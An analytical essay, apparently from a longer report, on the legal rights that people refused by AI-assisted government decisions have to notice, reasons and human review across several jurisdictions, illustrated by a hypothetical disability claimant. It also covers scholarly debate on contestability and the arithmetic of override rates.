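From 10 December 2026, Australia will require a broad but weak form of notice. Organisations covered by its Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to describe in their privacy policies any computer program that uses personal information to make a decision with significant effects, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The rule would probably cover a summariser like Denise's. But claimants would have to read the agency's privacy policy to learn that the tool existed, and they still wouldn't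 know whether the agency had used it on their own claim.

Europeans and Britons can also find out by asking an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, whether or not an official signed. An AI summary of Denise's medical letters is personal data about her, so a request should normally produce the page with the wrong figure on it. Exemptions exist, including one in British law for immigration control, which could affect the asylum seekers whose interviews the Home Office summarises. A British benefits claimant usually has one month to ask for a reconsideration, but the department also has a month to answer a data request, so Denise would have had to ask for her review before she could count on seeing the mistake.

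### Learning the reasons

A notice that an agency used AI doesn't help much unless the person can also see what went wrong. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation should explain which factors contributed to the decision, whether it profiled the person and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. Denise would have seen the mistake at once if her letter had included the figure of 200 metres, but not if it had mentioned only "the medical evidence".

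In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people are owed for an automated decision, in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court held that this means the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to the person's data. A formula alone isn't enough, and the firm can't simply refuse to explain by claiming trade secrecy. As Rijo explains, it must submit that claim to the competent authority or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Agencies that buy their models from private suppliers will often face the same conflict.

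The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of telling an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. These explanations are easy to produce and understand, but Huang and Grote doubt that they give a person enough to demand that the organisation revoke the decision, especially where the cause is an error in the data.

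Denise's case helps show why. An algorithm that generates counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the outcome, with no information about which inputs are false. It might report that Denise would have qualified if she had also needed help with dressing. That could be true, but it would draw her attention away from the walking distance. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. For an error like this one, it would be simpler to show the claimant the facts the agency relied on and ask whether they are right.

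The written reasons may also have little to do with how the official reached the decision. Australian Public Law's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) points out that predictive AI can give overworked officials recommendations to rubber-stamp, and generative AI can then write reasons for them. The fluent refusal letter that Teague's drafting tool wrote is very weak evidence that Teague opened the consultant's report.

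Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is more useful to someone in Denise's position, because it covers decisions that an official bases on a high-risk system's output. The person affected can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict the right. The right may also be unusable for now, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. Article 86 provides only an explanation, so the person has to find another way to challenge the decision.

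### Asking, and what happens in the meantime

Under the ICO's draft, organisations should help people make representations easily and quickly, and must make clear how to contest a decision. The ICO expects most people to exercise all their rights at once by challenging the outcome, without knowing which safeguard they are using. Spot checks by the agency don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person must be able to start the review.

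In the United States, M-25-21 lets agencies extend an existing appeal process to cover decisions made with AI, and directs them to avoid burdening the person unnecessarily. This helps claimants, who have only one procedure to find. But reviewers in an old process may not know that a new tool wrote the page in front of them, in which case they have no particular reason to compare it with the original documents.

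Asking for a review doesn't necessarily stop the agency from acting on the decision. Neither the GDPR's Article 22 nor the UK's Article 22C suspends a decision during a review. An agency may therefore start recovering an alleged debt, or stop a payment, before a human has looked at the case. Finnish administrative law, by contrast, generally bars authorities from enforcing a decision that is still open to challenge, though other statutes make exceptions.

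Under American constitutional law, whether a person gets a hearing before losing a government benefit depends partly on need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off somebody's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that they could stop disability insurance payments first and hold the full hearing afterwards, partly because people don't have to be poor to receive that benefit.

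A pause helps people who stand to lose something they already have. It would not have helped Denise, who was applying for the first time and had no payment for the agency to continue. She would have needed a quick review or an interim payment.

### Who reviews, with what file, and how soon

In guidance quoted in an ICO article, European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The newer British draft adds that reviewers should have all the relevant data and the original facts that the system used, and must consider any new evidence from the person. They also need training in what the system can and can't do.

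Denise's internal review would fail this test because it was based on the summary alone. But the draft doesn't require a reviewer from outside the team that made the decision, so a colleague from the same team would be acceptable if she opened the original file. Guidance also can't give her the time to read forty pages, so an agency could formally comply by giving reviewers full access to files they are always too busy to open.

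The ICO wants organisations to record each review and monitor the results. Monitoring can expose a faulty system only if the reviewers catch its errors. If an agency's reviewers all read the same faulty summaries, they would change very few decisions, and the agency might conclude that its system was working well.

British organisations must respond to a request under these safeguards within a month, which they can extend by two more if the request is complex or the person makes several. Three months is a long time to go without an income. The M-25-21 memorandum calls for "timely" human review but sets no number of days. AI can help claimants write better appeals, but it may also lengthen delays by making it easier to complain. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many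 courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

### What a successful review changes

The British safeguard requires a review in which the organisation could change its decision. Article 22C doesn't specify what the organisation must do after changing it. The article contains nothing about paying arrears, reversing a penalty or correcting other decisions that used the same faulty output.

Data protection law also lets people require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them. This right, like the right to a copy, doesn't depend on who made the decision. Denise could use it to have 200 changed to 20, so that the wrong figure didn't reappear in her next assessment. The correction wouldn't by itself reverse the refusal. It also wouldn't help other claimants whose letters the tool had misread, unless somebody at the agency realised her case was part of a wider problem and looked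 for the others.

### Tribunal and court

If an internal review fails, British claimants may be able to go to a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court. In *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, Alshehri (2025) treats this review system as inseparable from the decision-making it checks.

A social security tribunal is the most helpful route for somebody like Denise. It can hear her evidence, read the original letters and make the award itself. She doesn't have to prove that AI was at fault, or even know that it was involved. This is a large advantage over the AI-specific rights, and it explains how she could win in November without anybody discovering the summariser's mistake. But the agency might also learn nothing from losing, because the tribunal can overturn a refusal without finding out what caused it.

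An ombudsman investigates poor administration and usually ends with recommendations. In a judicial review, a court considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Judicial review is normally a last resort for people who have no adequate appeal, but it can reveal the AI's role in a decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a public body has a "duty of candour" once proceedings start, and even in correspondence beforehand. The body must disclose all the information relevant to the issues, so that the claimant and the court accurately understand how it made the decision. A claimant still needs some reason to suspect the software before raising it as an issue.

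### When an official signs

At almost every step, the stronger rights depend on the decision being solely automated. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's councils, observes that in data protection law, human review both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is one of the things the organisation must provide if it is. An agency that puts a human at the end of its process can therefore remove the claimant's right under Article 22C to ask for another human to review the decision.

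Rijo traces the distinction between solely automated decisions and other decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred court decisions that assessed human behaviour from resting solely on automated processing. An EU directive extended the idea in 1995. The distinction probably caused less trouble when these laws were written. Agencies now commonly use AI to prepare a decision that an official then issues, and under the old wording the official's involvement counts as a sufficient safeguard.

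| Rule | Does it cover a decision that an official signs? | Does it provide human review? | Is it in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the official's part is a token, or a score is decisive | Yes, for contract and consent; otherwise national law decides | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Only if there was no meaningful human involvement | Yes | Since February 2026 |
| Finland's Administrative Procedure Act | No, unless the official assessed only part of the case and the system then decided it | Yes, free of charge | Since May 2023 |
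| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No, only an explanation | Doubtful before December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact uses | "When appropriate" | Yes, but the public cannot enforce it |
| Australia's privacy policy rule | Yes | No, only a general description | From 10 December 2026 |

No rule in the table gives someone in Denise's position an enforceable right to a human reviewer. The rules that create this right mostly exclude decisions like hers, and those that cover such decisions offer weaker protections.

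M-25-21 comes closest in its wording, because section 4(b)(vi) covers "AI-enabled decisions", including those an official has signed. But the duty applies only to high-impact uses and exempts pilot programmes, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive it. OMB adds in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". An American refused a review would have to rely on the law of the benefit programme or on the Constitution.

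The Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the Australian government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear path for people to seek review. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. The framework is still only planned, so for now Australians rely on the ordinary law of review and appeal.

Under British law, a decision that an official has signed still counts as solely automated if the official's involvement wasn't meaningful. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the official should have the power and competence to change the result, and should take account of the relevant data every time. If an agency checks only one decision in twenty, the other nineteen are solely automated.

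On that reading, Teague's refusal of Denise could well be solely automated, because he had the authority to reject the draft but didn't look at the evidence that should have decided the claim. If so, Denise had all four safeguards, and the agency also faced a stricter rule because her claim consisted largely of health data. The law allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or a law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest. Agencies that handle disability claims therefore have a strong incentive to insist that their officials' involvement is meaningful.

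Denise could hardly prove otherwise, because the agency holds the records of how long Teague had the file open and which documents he looked at. The ICO's draft asks organisations to record how the human was involved, but doesn't require them to send that record to the person. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* argues more bluntly that the public sector gets round some of the law's restrictions by pointing to human input. Article 22D also lets ministers define by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test without a new Act.

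Some automated decisions may fall outside the right to human review even when no human signs them off. The ICO's draft excludes systems that apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's till that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. The regulator plainly means to exclude trivial cases, and its draft does cover a system that profiles people to work out their benefits. It is less clear whether the draft covers a program that applies a fixed income rule to thousands of claims. Finland's statute covers this kind of system and provides for human review, on the sensible view that a fixed rule can be wrong or be applied to wrong facts.

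### Scores that settle the outcome

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a machine's output was already a decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied, in effect, that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A narrower reading would have left the applicant with nobody to question, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied making any decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

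In government, this reasoning would cover a fraud score or a visa risk rating that officials nearly always follow. Nobody would have to show that a particular official was careless. Evidence of the general pattern could be enough, and a published override rate would supply some of it. If officials departed from a score in one case in a thousand, an agency would find it hard to argue that they didn't draw strongly on it, although a very accurate score would produce the same rate.

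The SCHUFA judgment concerned a private bureau and a private lender, so a court would have to extend it to cover a public agency that both produces a score and acts on it. Denise's risk score did not lead to her refusal, though the seven-week delay it caused might itself be a significant effect. Her refusal resulted from a summary, which is not a score. A court could reason that Teague drew strongly on the summary, but the judgment doesn't go that far. British courts may take account of the judgment but are not bound by it, and they now have a differently worded statute to interpret.

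### What the agency knew about its tool

A third approach uses English public law instead of data protection law. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that public law already requires authorities to inquire into the AI tools they rely on, and bases this argument on a dispute about grammar schools.

In 1976, a newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its selective grammar schools and drop a plan to turn them into comprehensives. It had only a few months to choose the pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the decision was unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan, but he lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had put the right question to himself and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information",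 a phrase quoted in *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*. He failed that test because, although he knew about the teachers' threat, he hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry includes checking whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson similarly tells local councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

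An official's signature doesn't weaken this argument, as it can weaken one based on the data protection rules. By signing, Teague made the decision the agency's own, so the agency has to show that it had an adequate basis for trusting what he read. If it had never tested how often the summariser misquotes medical letters, a court might decide that it hadn't taken reasonable steps to inform itself.

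A claimant would still find it hard to win, because the courts mostly let the authority decide what inquiries to make. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if further inquiry would have been sensible or desirable. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more irrational it is not to know whether the tool works. That seems right for an authority that has run no tests, but it is less convincing for one that has run a few poor tests, since a court applying the ordinary standard would probably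 accept them.

The Court of Appeal has already come close to this position on different legal grounds. In 2020, in *Bridges*, it ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court did not accept the supplier's wish for secrecy as an excuse. That part of the ruling rested on a statutory duty requiring public bodies to consider discrimination, so it doesn't establish a general duty to check that a tool is accurate, but it does show that a court can ask what an authority knew about its software before using it.

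A court that accepted Huq's argument in full would still check what the agency knew about the tool, not whether the figure in Denise's file was right. An agency could test its summariser thoroughly, find it accurate on 98 per cent of pages, reasonably rely on it and still refuse her because of a page it got wrong. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave a lecture on the ways in which judicial review "is and is not yet adequately suited" to scrutinising AI. A challenge based on the *Tameside* duty suits a charity that wants to challenge a whole system, or a visitor whose visa refusal carries only a narrow right of appeal. If the challenge succeeds, the court will usually quash the decision and send it back to the agency to decide again, whereas the tribunal could award Denise her benefit itself.

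## The arguments for and against human review and disclosure

Denise Harlow has no clear right to a human review under the rules written for AI, because an official signed her refusal. Whether legislators should give her one depends on what the review would achieve. Some scholars want to give people stronger means of challenging decisions about them. Others doubt that such challenges do much good and would rather require agencies to prove that their tools work before using them.

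### Rules hidden in software

In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008) argued that twentieth-century procedures could no longer hold automated agencies to account. Under American administrative law, an agency must give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides their case, and it consults the public before making a general rule. Public consultation settles policy questions that people would otherwise raise one case at a time, and each procedure makes up for the limits of the other. Automated systems decide cases and make rules at the same time, because whoever writes the program also decides what the rule means.

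Suppose the law grants a benefit to anyone who cannot reliably walk 50 metres, and a programmer leaves out the word "reliably". The agency has changed the rule without consulting anybody. A hearing might correct the result for one claimant, but the software would apply the shortened rule to the next. Citron concludes that an "inquisitorial model of quality control" should partly replace hearings. In an inquisitorial procedure, the person in charge investigates instead of waiting for two sides to present evidence.

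One objection is that this suits software with written rules better than the tools agencies now buy. Nobody wrote down the rule a language model follows when it condenses a medical letter, so an investigator has no code to compare with the statute, though she can still test what the tool does. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies pilot a system on real data before deploying it, and keep records good enough to reproduce the same outputs from the same inputs when somebody brings a challenge. The second recommendation is hard to follow with a language model, which may summarise the same letter differently the next day, so Denise's agency would have to keep the actual page that Paul Teague read.

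### A right to contest

Citron's remedy relies on institutions to look for errors. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) want the affected person to be able to start the search as well. American proposals had concentrated on impact assessments and audits, which examine a system as a whole. Kaminski and Urban argue "instead—or really, in addition" for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They start from the premise that being able to challenge a decision with significant effects is a core principle of the rule of law. An audit cannot replace that challenge, because auditors might find that a summariser misreads one letter in fifty without finding that it misread Denise's.

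A right to human review would cost money. If an agency automates to save time, and everybody it refuses can demand an hour of an official's attention, much of the saving disappears. Kaminski and Urban examined several schemes that already handle challenges in bulk, including the American procedure for disputing a credit card charge and the system for removing material from websites on copyright grounds. These schemes show that it is workable to let large numbers of people challenge decisions on some kinds of question. But it is much easier to settle whether a shop charged somebody twice than how far a person with a damaged disc can walk.

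### Grounds for a challenge

A claimant with a right to contest still needs something to put in front of the reviewer. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- The person doesn't know why the agency decided as it did.
- She has an explanation but no means of checking it.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- A forum exists, but it has no clear standards for deciding.
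- She wins, and nothing changes.

Laws that require explanations address the first of these. Denise's internal review failed at the second, because nobody showed her the summary. Stewart argues that people need evidence to check the facts the system used, to compare their treatment with that of similar people, and to test whether different inputs would have changed the result.

He supports this with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields from hiring to government benefits. Of the disputes that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and one of the 11 in which they obtained none. Four of the challengers who lost without evidence had received detailed explanations. The one successful case without evidence concerned California's unemployment agency, which reversed mass lockouts after a public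 outcry and pressure from legislators.

Stewart doesn't claim that access to evidence caused the victories. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may win both access and the verdict. In borderline disputes, he also recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if they could only allege bias in general terms. This made well-founded complaints more likely to count as cases with access. The better argument for his view is that a reviewer without evidence cannot separate good complaints from bad ones, a procedural point that needs no statistics.

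Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much evidence a person should need to challenge a decision. Evidence meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. It meets the *overturn standard* if it is enough to change the decision. They define contestability by the lower, triggering standard. Under it, Denise need only point out that the summary gives 200 metres and the letter 20, and the agency must then reread the file. If the agency required her to meet the overturn standard first, she would have to prove her whole claim just to get a review.

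*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* concentrates on the higher standard, and asks what evidence should change a decision-maker's mind by the decision-maker's own standards. In the paper's simple account of a decision, an agency wants to know a fact it can't observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. It records some features of the person, *x*, uses a model to estimate the probability *p*(*x*) that the fact is true, and decides in the person's favour if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This can go wrong if the model estimates the probability badly, the recorded features are false, or the features leave out something that matters.

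Common explanation methods don't establish any of these for the case in hand. Suppose a rejected borrower learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That looks absurd, and suggests that the model makes mistakes about people somewhat like her. It could still be right about her. The paper proposes three kinds of evidence that go further:

- **Incorrect feature values.** The person shows that a recorded fact is false and that the true one would change the result.
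- **Overruling evidence.** She supplies a relevant fact that the model never considered.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** Other models with an equally good claim to be right disagree about her.

The last kind involves a calculation. Suppose there are 100 equally well-supported models, of which 30 would accept a person and 70 would refuse her. If she should be accepted, 70 of them are wrong, and if she should be refused, 30 are. An agency that picked one at random therefore had at least a 30 per cent chance of picking a model that misjudges her. The paper counts this as evidence that can justify reversal. That seems too strong, because the figure measures the risk in choosing a model at random and doesn't show which models are right. It is a very good reason to look at the case again, so it belongs with the triggering standard.

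Giving people this much evidence could be expensive and could teach some of them how to cheat. Huang and Grote admit that people who are already privileged would find cheating easiest, and that many claimants would need a trained case worker to understand the evidence. Landau and colleagues call for research on "out-of-control" contestability, such as bots flooding an agency with comments. To limit gaming, Stewart proposes letting a person test altered inputs up to 50 times on a copy of the system, but never on the live one. For fraud detection, only a licensed representative could run the tests. On cost, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that a decision-maker that can't afford to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

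Most of this work assumes that the machine decides alone. Huang and Grote set aside cases where a human makes the final decision, because the claimant would then also have to find out what the human did with the recommendation. Stewart does consider such cases, and argues that if a trivial change to the input greatly changes the score, and the agency insists that its official reached the same conclusion independently, the agency should explain why it uses the score at all.

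### A good decision instead of a human one

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible justifications for such a right: that humans are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons, that the state owes each person individual and reasoned treatment, and that machine decisions cause wider harm to society. He finds that none of them supports a general right. Machines often make fewer mistakes in high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, and returning decisions to humans can reproduce the same unfair pattern of errors in larger numbers. Human minds are also not obviously easier to inspect than software.

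Huq argues that machines should not decide where nothing measurable tracks what matters, or where the decision calls for moral judgment. For other decisions, Huq argues, people should have an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which includes due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

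In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, published in Psyche, Huq makes two objections to appeals. He writes that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes, citing research that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. He also expects better-off people to appeal more often, whether or not the machine was wrong about them. When a formula replaced school exams in the pandemic, wealthy families were well placed to contest low grades, and nobody contests a grade that is too high. Huq would therefore enforce the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman.

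The second complaint rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of the refusals they see, its reviewers reverse 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| Who appeals | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people wrongly refused, 50 rightly refused | 30 | 5 | 75 |
| 10 people wrongly refused, 190 rightly refused | 6 | 19 | 113 |

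The same reviewers reduce errors in the first row and add them in the second, so Huq is right that an appeal system can add errors. But an agency might reasonably care more about a disabled person left without an income than about a benefit paid in error, and appeals could then be worth having even in the second case.

Huq's main example supports his argument less than he suggests. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent by algorithm alone, and about 85 per cent of those flags were false. When officials worked with the system in the same period, about 44 per cent of the fraud findings were false. Huq points out that this is little better than tossing a coin, and questions whether any affordable system would work well enough. That is a fair question for Michigan, but a claimant would still have much preferred to have officials involved.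 The figures don't prove that the officials caused the lower error rate, since they may have handled different kinds of claims.

Huq's position faces a harder test when the data can't represent a person's circumstances. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if about 30 per cent of the claims it scores at 30 per cent contain an error or fraud. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include how errors fall on vulnerable groups and whether better technology was available. Suppose that Denise's claim scored 30 per cent because she had moved house twice in a year. She moved first because she could no longer climb to her third-floor flat, and again when a temporary let ended. The model has no field for these reasons. An audit would pass its score because it is correct for people who move twice, yet anyone who heard her explanation would think her claim less suspicious.

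Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a hospital's model predicts that a patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much of it. The model can be 95 per cent accurate and still be wrong about him for a reason he could explain in a sentence.

Designers could add the missing field, as a defender of Huq might suggest, but the next claimant will have some other unusual fact. A stronger defense is that reviewers who listen to explanations will also believe false ones. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* offers a theorem that considering extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. However, the theorem assumes a decision-maker who uses all the evidence perfectly, and no reviewer in a benefits office does.

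The law provides a firmer answer than the theorem. Landau and colleagues argue that automated criteria must never displace those in the statute. If the legal test is "medical necessity", a person with a right to contest the decision must be able to present relevant facts that the automated process left out. On this view, a claimant with such a fact can object that the agency hasn't yet applied the legal test to her, without having to show that humans are more accurate than machines. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make a related objection, that automated decisions often favour quantifiable data so heavily that the nature of the decision changes, though they agree that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

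The test case is therefore evidence against replacing appeals with audits. It doesn't show that a human must make the first decision, and it only weakly supports the claim that a human must hear the appeal, since a language model could now read Denise's explanation too. One response to unequal access to appeals is to let organisations bring challenges. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. A disability charity with such a right could challenge the summariser on behalf of all the claimants who would never have appealed.

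### Human oversight as an excuse

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is concerned with human oversight, not with review on request. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that prescribe such oversight, 20 of which restrict decisions made solely by automated means. His argument runs like this:

1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
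2. Most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.
4. When an algorithm harms somebody, the agency and the supplier can shift the blame to the person who should have caught the error.

Denise's refusal would fit the pattern. If a newspaper took up her case, the agency could truthfully reply that Teague had access to the consultant's letter and the authority to reject the draft. It would be less willing to discuss how many claims it gave him that day, or whether it had ever measured how often its officials catch a wrong figure.

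Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. First, before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the tool is suitable, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned form of human oversight works. If the tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human in charge. Second, the agency would publish its justification, and could not start using the tool until the public had reviewed and approved it.

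Poor oversight is better than none, since an official who catches a third of the errors spares a third of the people who would have suffered from them. Green would keep the official's check, but he wants agencies to stop treating its existence as the reason a tool is safe to adopt. He accepts Huq's view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but holds that justice to individuals requires human judgment where a decision depends on ethics or context.

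Green's remedy, a public approval process, is open to a version of his own criticism. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes how organisations win deference by displaying policies, training and review boards that change little in practice. A public approval process could also change little, and a faulty tool that had passed it would be harder to challenge than one that had not. A supplier may also update its model after the agency has tested it. Green's scheme does have one advantage, which is that somebody has the power to refuse a tool, whereas an overworked official can only try to limit the damage one case at a time. That power is useful only if the approving body demands good evidence, and demands it again when the tool changes.

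### Who reads what agencies publish

Disclosure helps people like Denise mainly through intermediaries, such as her adviser or a reporter, who scrutinise agencies on the public's behalf. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore recommends disclosure in layers, with a short summary for the general public and links to fuller material for advocates, watchdogs and researchers. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, suggests that agencies may have to pay to put technical reports into accessible formats and to train community groups to ask harder questions. He wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

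Intermediaries also need a way to make an agency respond. Karanicolas favours openness, but he warns that a broad focus on transparency can come at the expense of accountability, which also requires that the public be able to affect policy. For example, a charity that finds a flaw in a published assessment gains very little if nobody has to answer its letter.

Karanicolas would address the risk of gaming by letting agencies withhold information, but only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm outweighed the public interest. The amount of work disclosure takes depends on what the agency publishes. Agencies can count appeals easily, but they need skilled staff to find out why each one succeeded.

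Disclosure that reassures people without informing them is harder to guard against. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites research in China which found that respondents regarded policies as more legitimate when they had a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The article also warns that an agency can lose trust if it exposes its failings but offers no path to improvement. On O'Neill's view, the agency may deserve to lose that trust.

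### A register of appeals

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes "a public register of appeals, outcomes, and resulting rule amendments", which would connect publication to correction. The agency would also publish short deadlines for reviews, guarantee reviewers access to information about the system, and periodically examine recurring problems.

An entry in the register might give the type of decision, the tool involved, the ground of the challenge, the result and what the agency changed. An adviser who noticed five successful appeals over misreported walking distances could warn other claimants to check theirs. The register would therefore partly address Citron's worry that a hearing never reaches the rule inside the software, and Huq's worry that individual appeals leave a bad tool in place.

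The tribunal awarded Denise the benefit without learning about the summary, so her entry in the register would record a successful appeal and no change to any rule. To make the entry useful, the agency would have to trace the cause of each reversal. It would also have to list the cases it conceded before a hearing. Otherwise, it could keep its worst mistakes off the register by conceding early. Even a full register would omit people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

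### What the arguments need to be true

The main factual dispute is about how well humans check the work of machines. Huq's and Green's arguments depend on humans doing this unreliably. If the right that Kaminski and Urban argue for is meant to correct errors, reviewers must fix more decisions than they make worse. Both claims can be true because the tasks differ. Scanning thirty files for an unknown mistake is much harder than checking a particular figure that somebody has pointed out as wrong. Evidence that officials miss errors when scanning files therefore doesn't settle how well reviewers handle a specific complaint, especially if the reviewer sees only the original summary.

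Huq's case against individual appeals also depends on who brings them. If people with strong claims and little money mostly give up, appeals will correct few errors and widen the gap between rich and poor. If they appeal in large numbers, or a charity appeals for them, the objection is much weaker. Green's alternative works only if tests before adoption predict what officials do later, with a full caseload and an updated model.

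The case for disclosure depends on intermediaries using what agencies publish and on agencies then responding. The case for the register of appeals depends most on whether agencies fix their tools after losing, which a count of successful appeals cannot show.

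## What an override rate measures

An agency can count its overrides without finding out whether any of them were right. If its software stores both the AI's recommendation and the official's decision, producing the annual figure takes almost no work. Denise Harlow's refusal would count as an agreement, just like one that Paul Teague had checked line by line.

### Two offices with the same rate

Suppose that every decision is a yes or a no and has a right answer. Let *e* be the share of AI recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Officials override a fraction *c* of the wrong recommendations and a fraction *f* of the correct ones, so

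override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

A final decision is wrong if the official accepted a wrong recommendation or overrode a correct one, so

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Correcting a wrong recommendation raises the override rate and lowers the final error rate, while overriding a correct one raises both. Two offices can have the same override rate and very different final error rates. In this invented example, each office receives 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them wrong, and overrides 500 of the 10,000.

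| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 450 | 50 |
| Overrides of correct recommendations | 50 | 450 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 45% | 5% |
| False override rate | 0.6% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 600 (6%) | 1,400 (14%) |

If the officials had accepted every recommendation, each office would have made 1,000 wrong decisions. Office A's officials reduced that number by 400, while Office B's increased it by 400. Office B's officials overrode wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, so they would have done just as well by rejecting every twentieth recommendation without reading the file.

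With yes-or-no decisions, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Two override rates can be nearly equal even when the overrides differ greatly in quality, as in one of the hospital studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Doctors in that study overrode 77.4 per cent of automatic prescription warnings about allergies and 78.0 per cent of those about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

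Outsiders can draw one firm conclusion from a published override rate if they know the AI's error rate, *e*, from another source. Officials must override a recommendation to correct it, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by *e*. If an agency's AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its officials override 1 per cent of recommendations, they catch at most one error in ten, and at least 9 per cent of final decisions are wrong.

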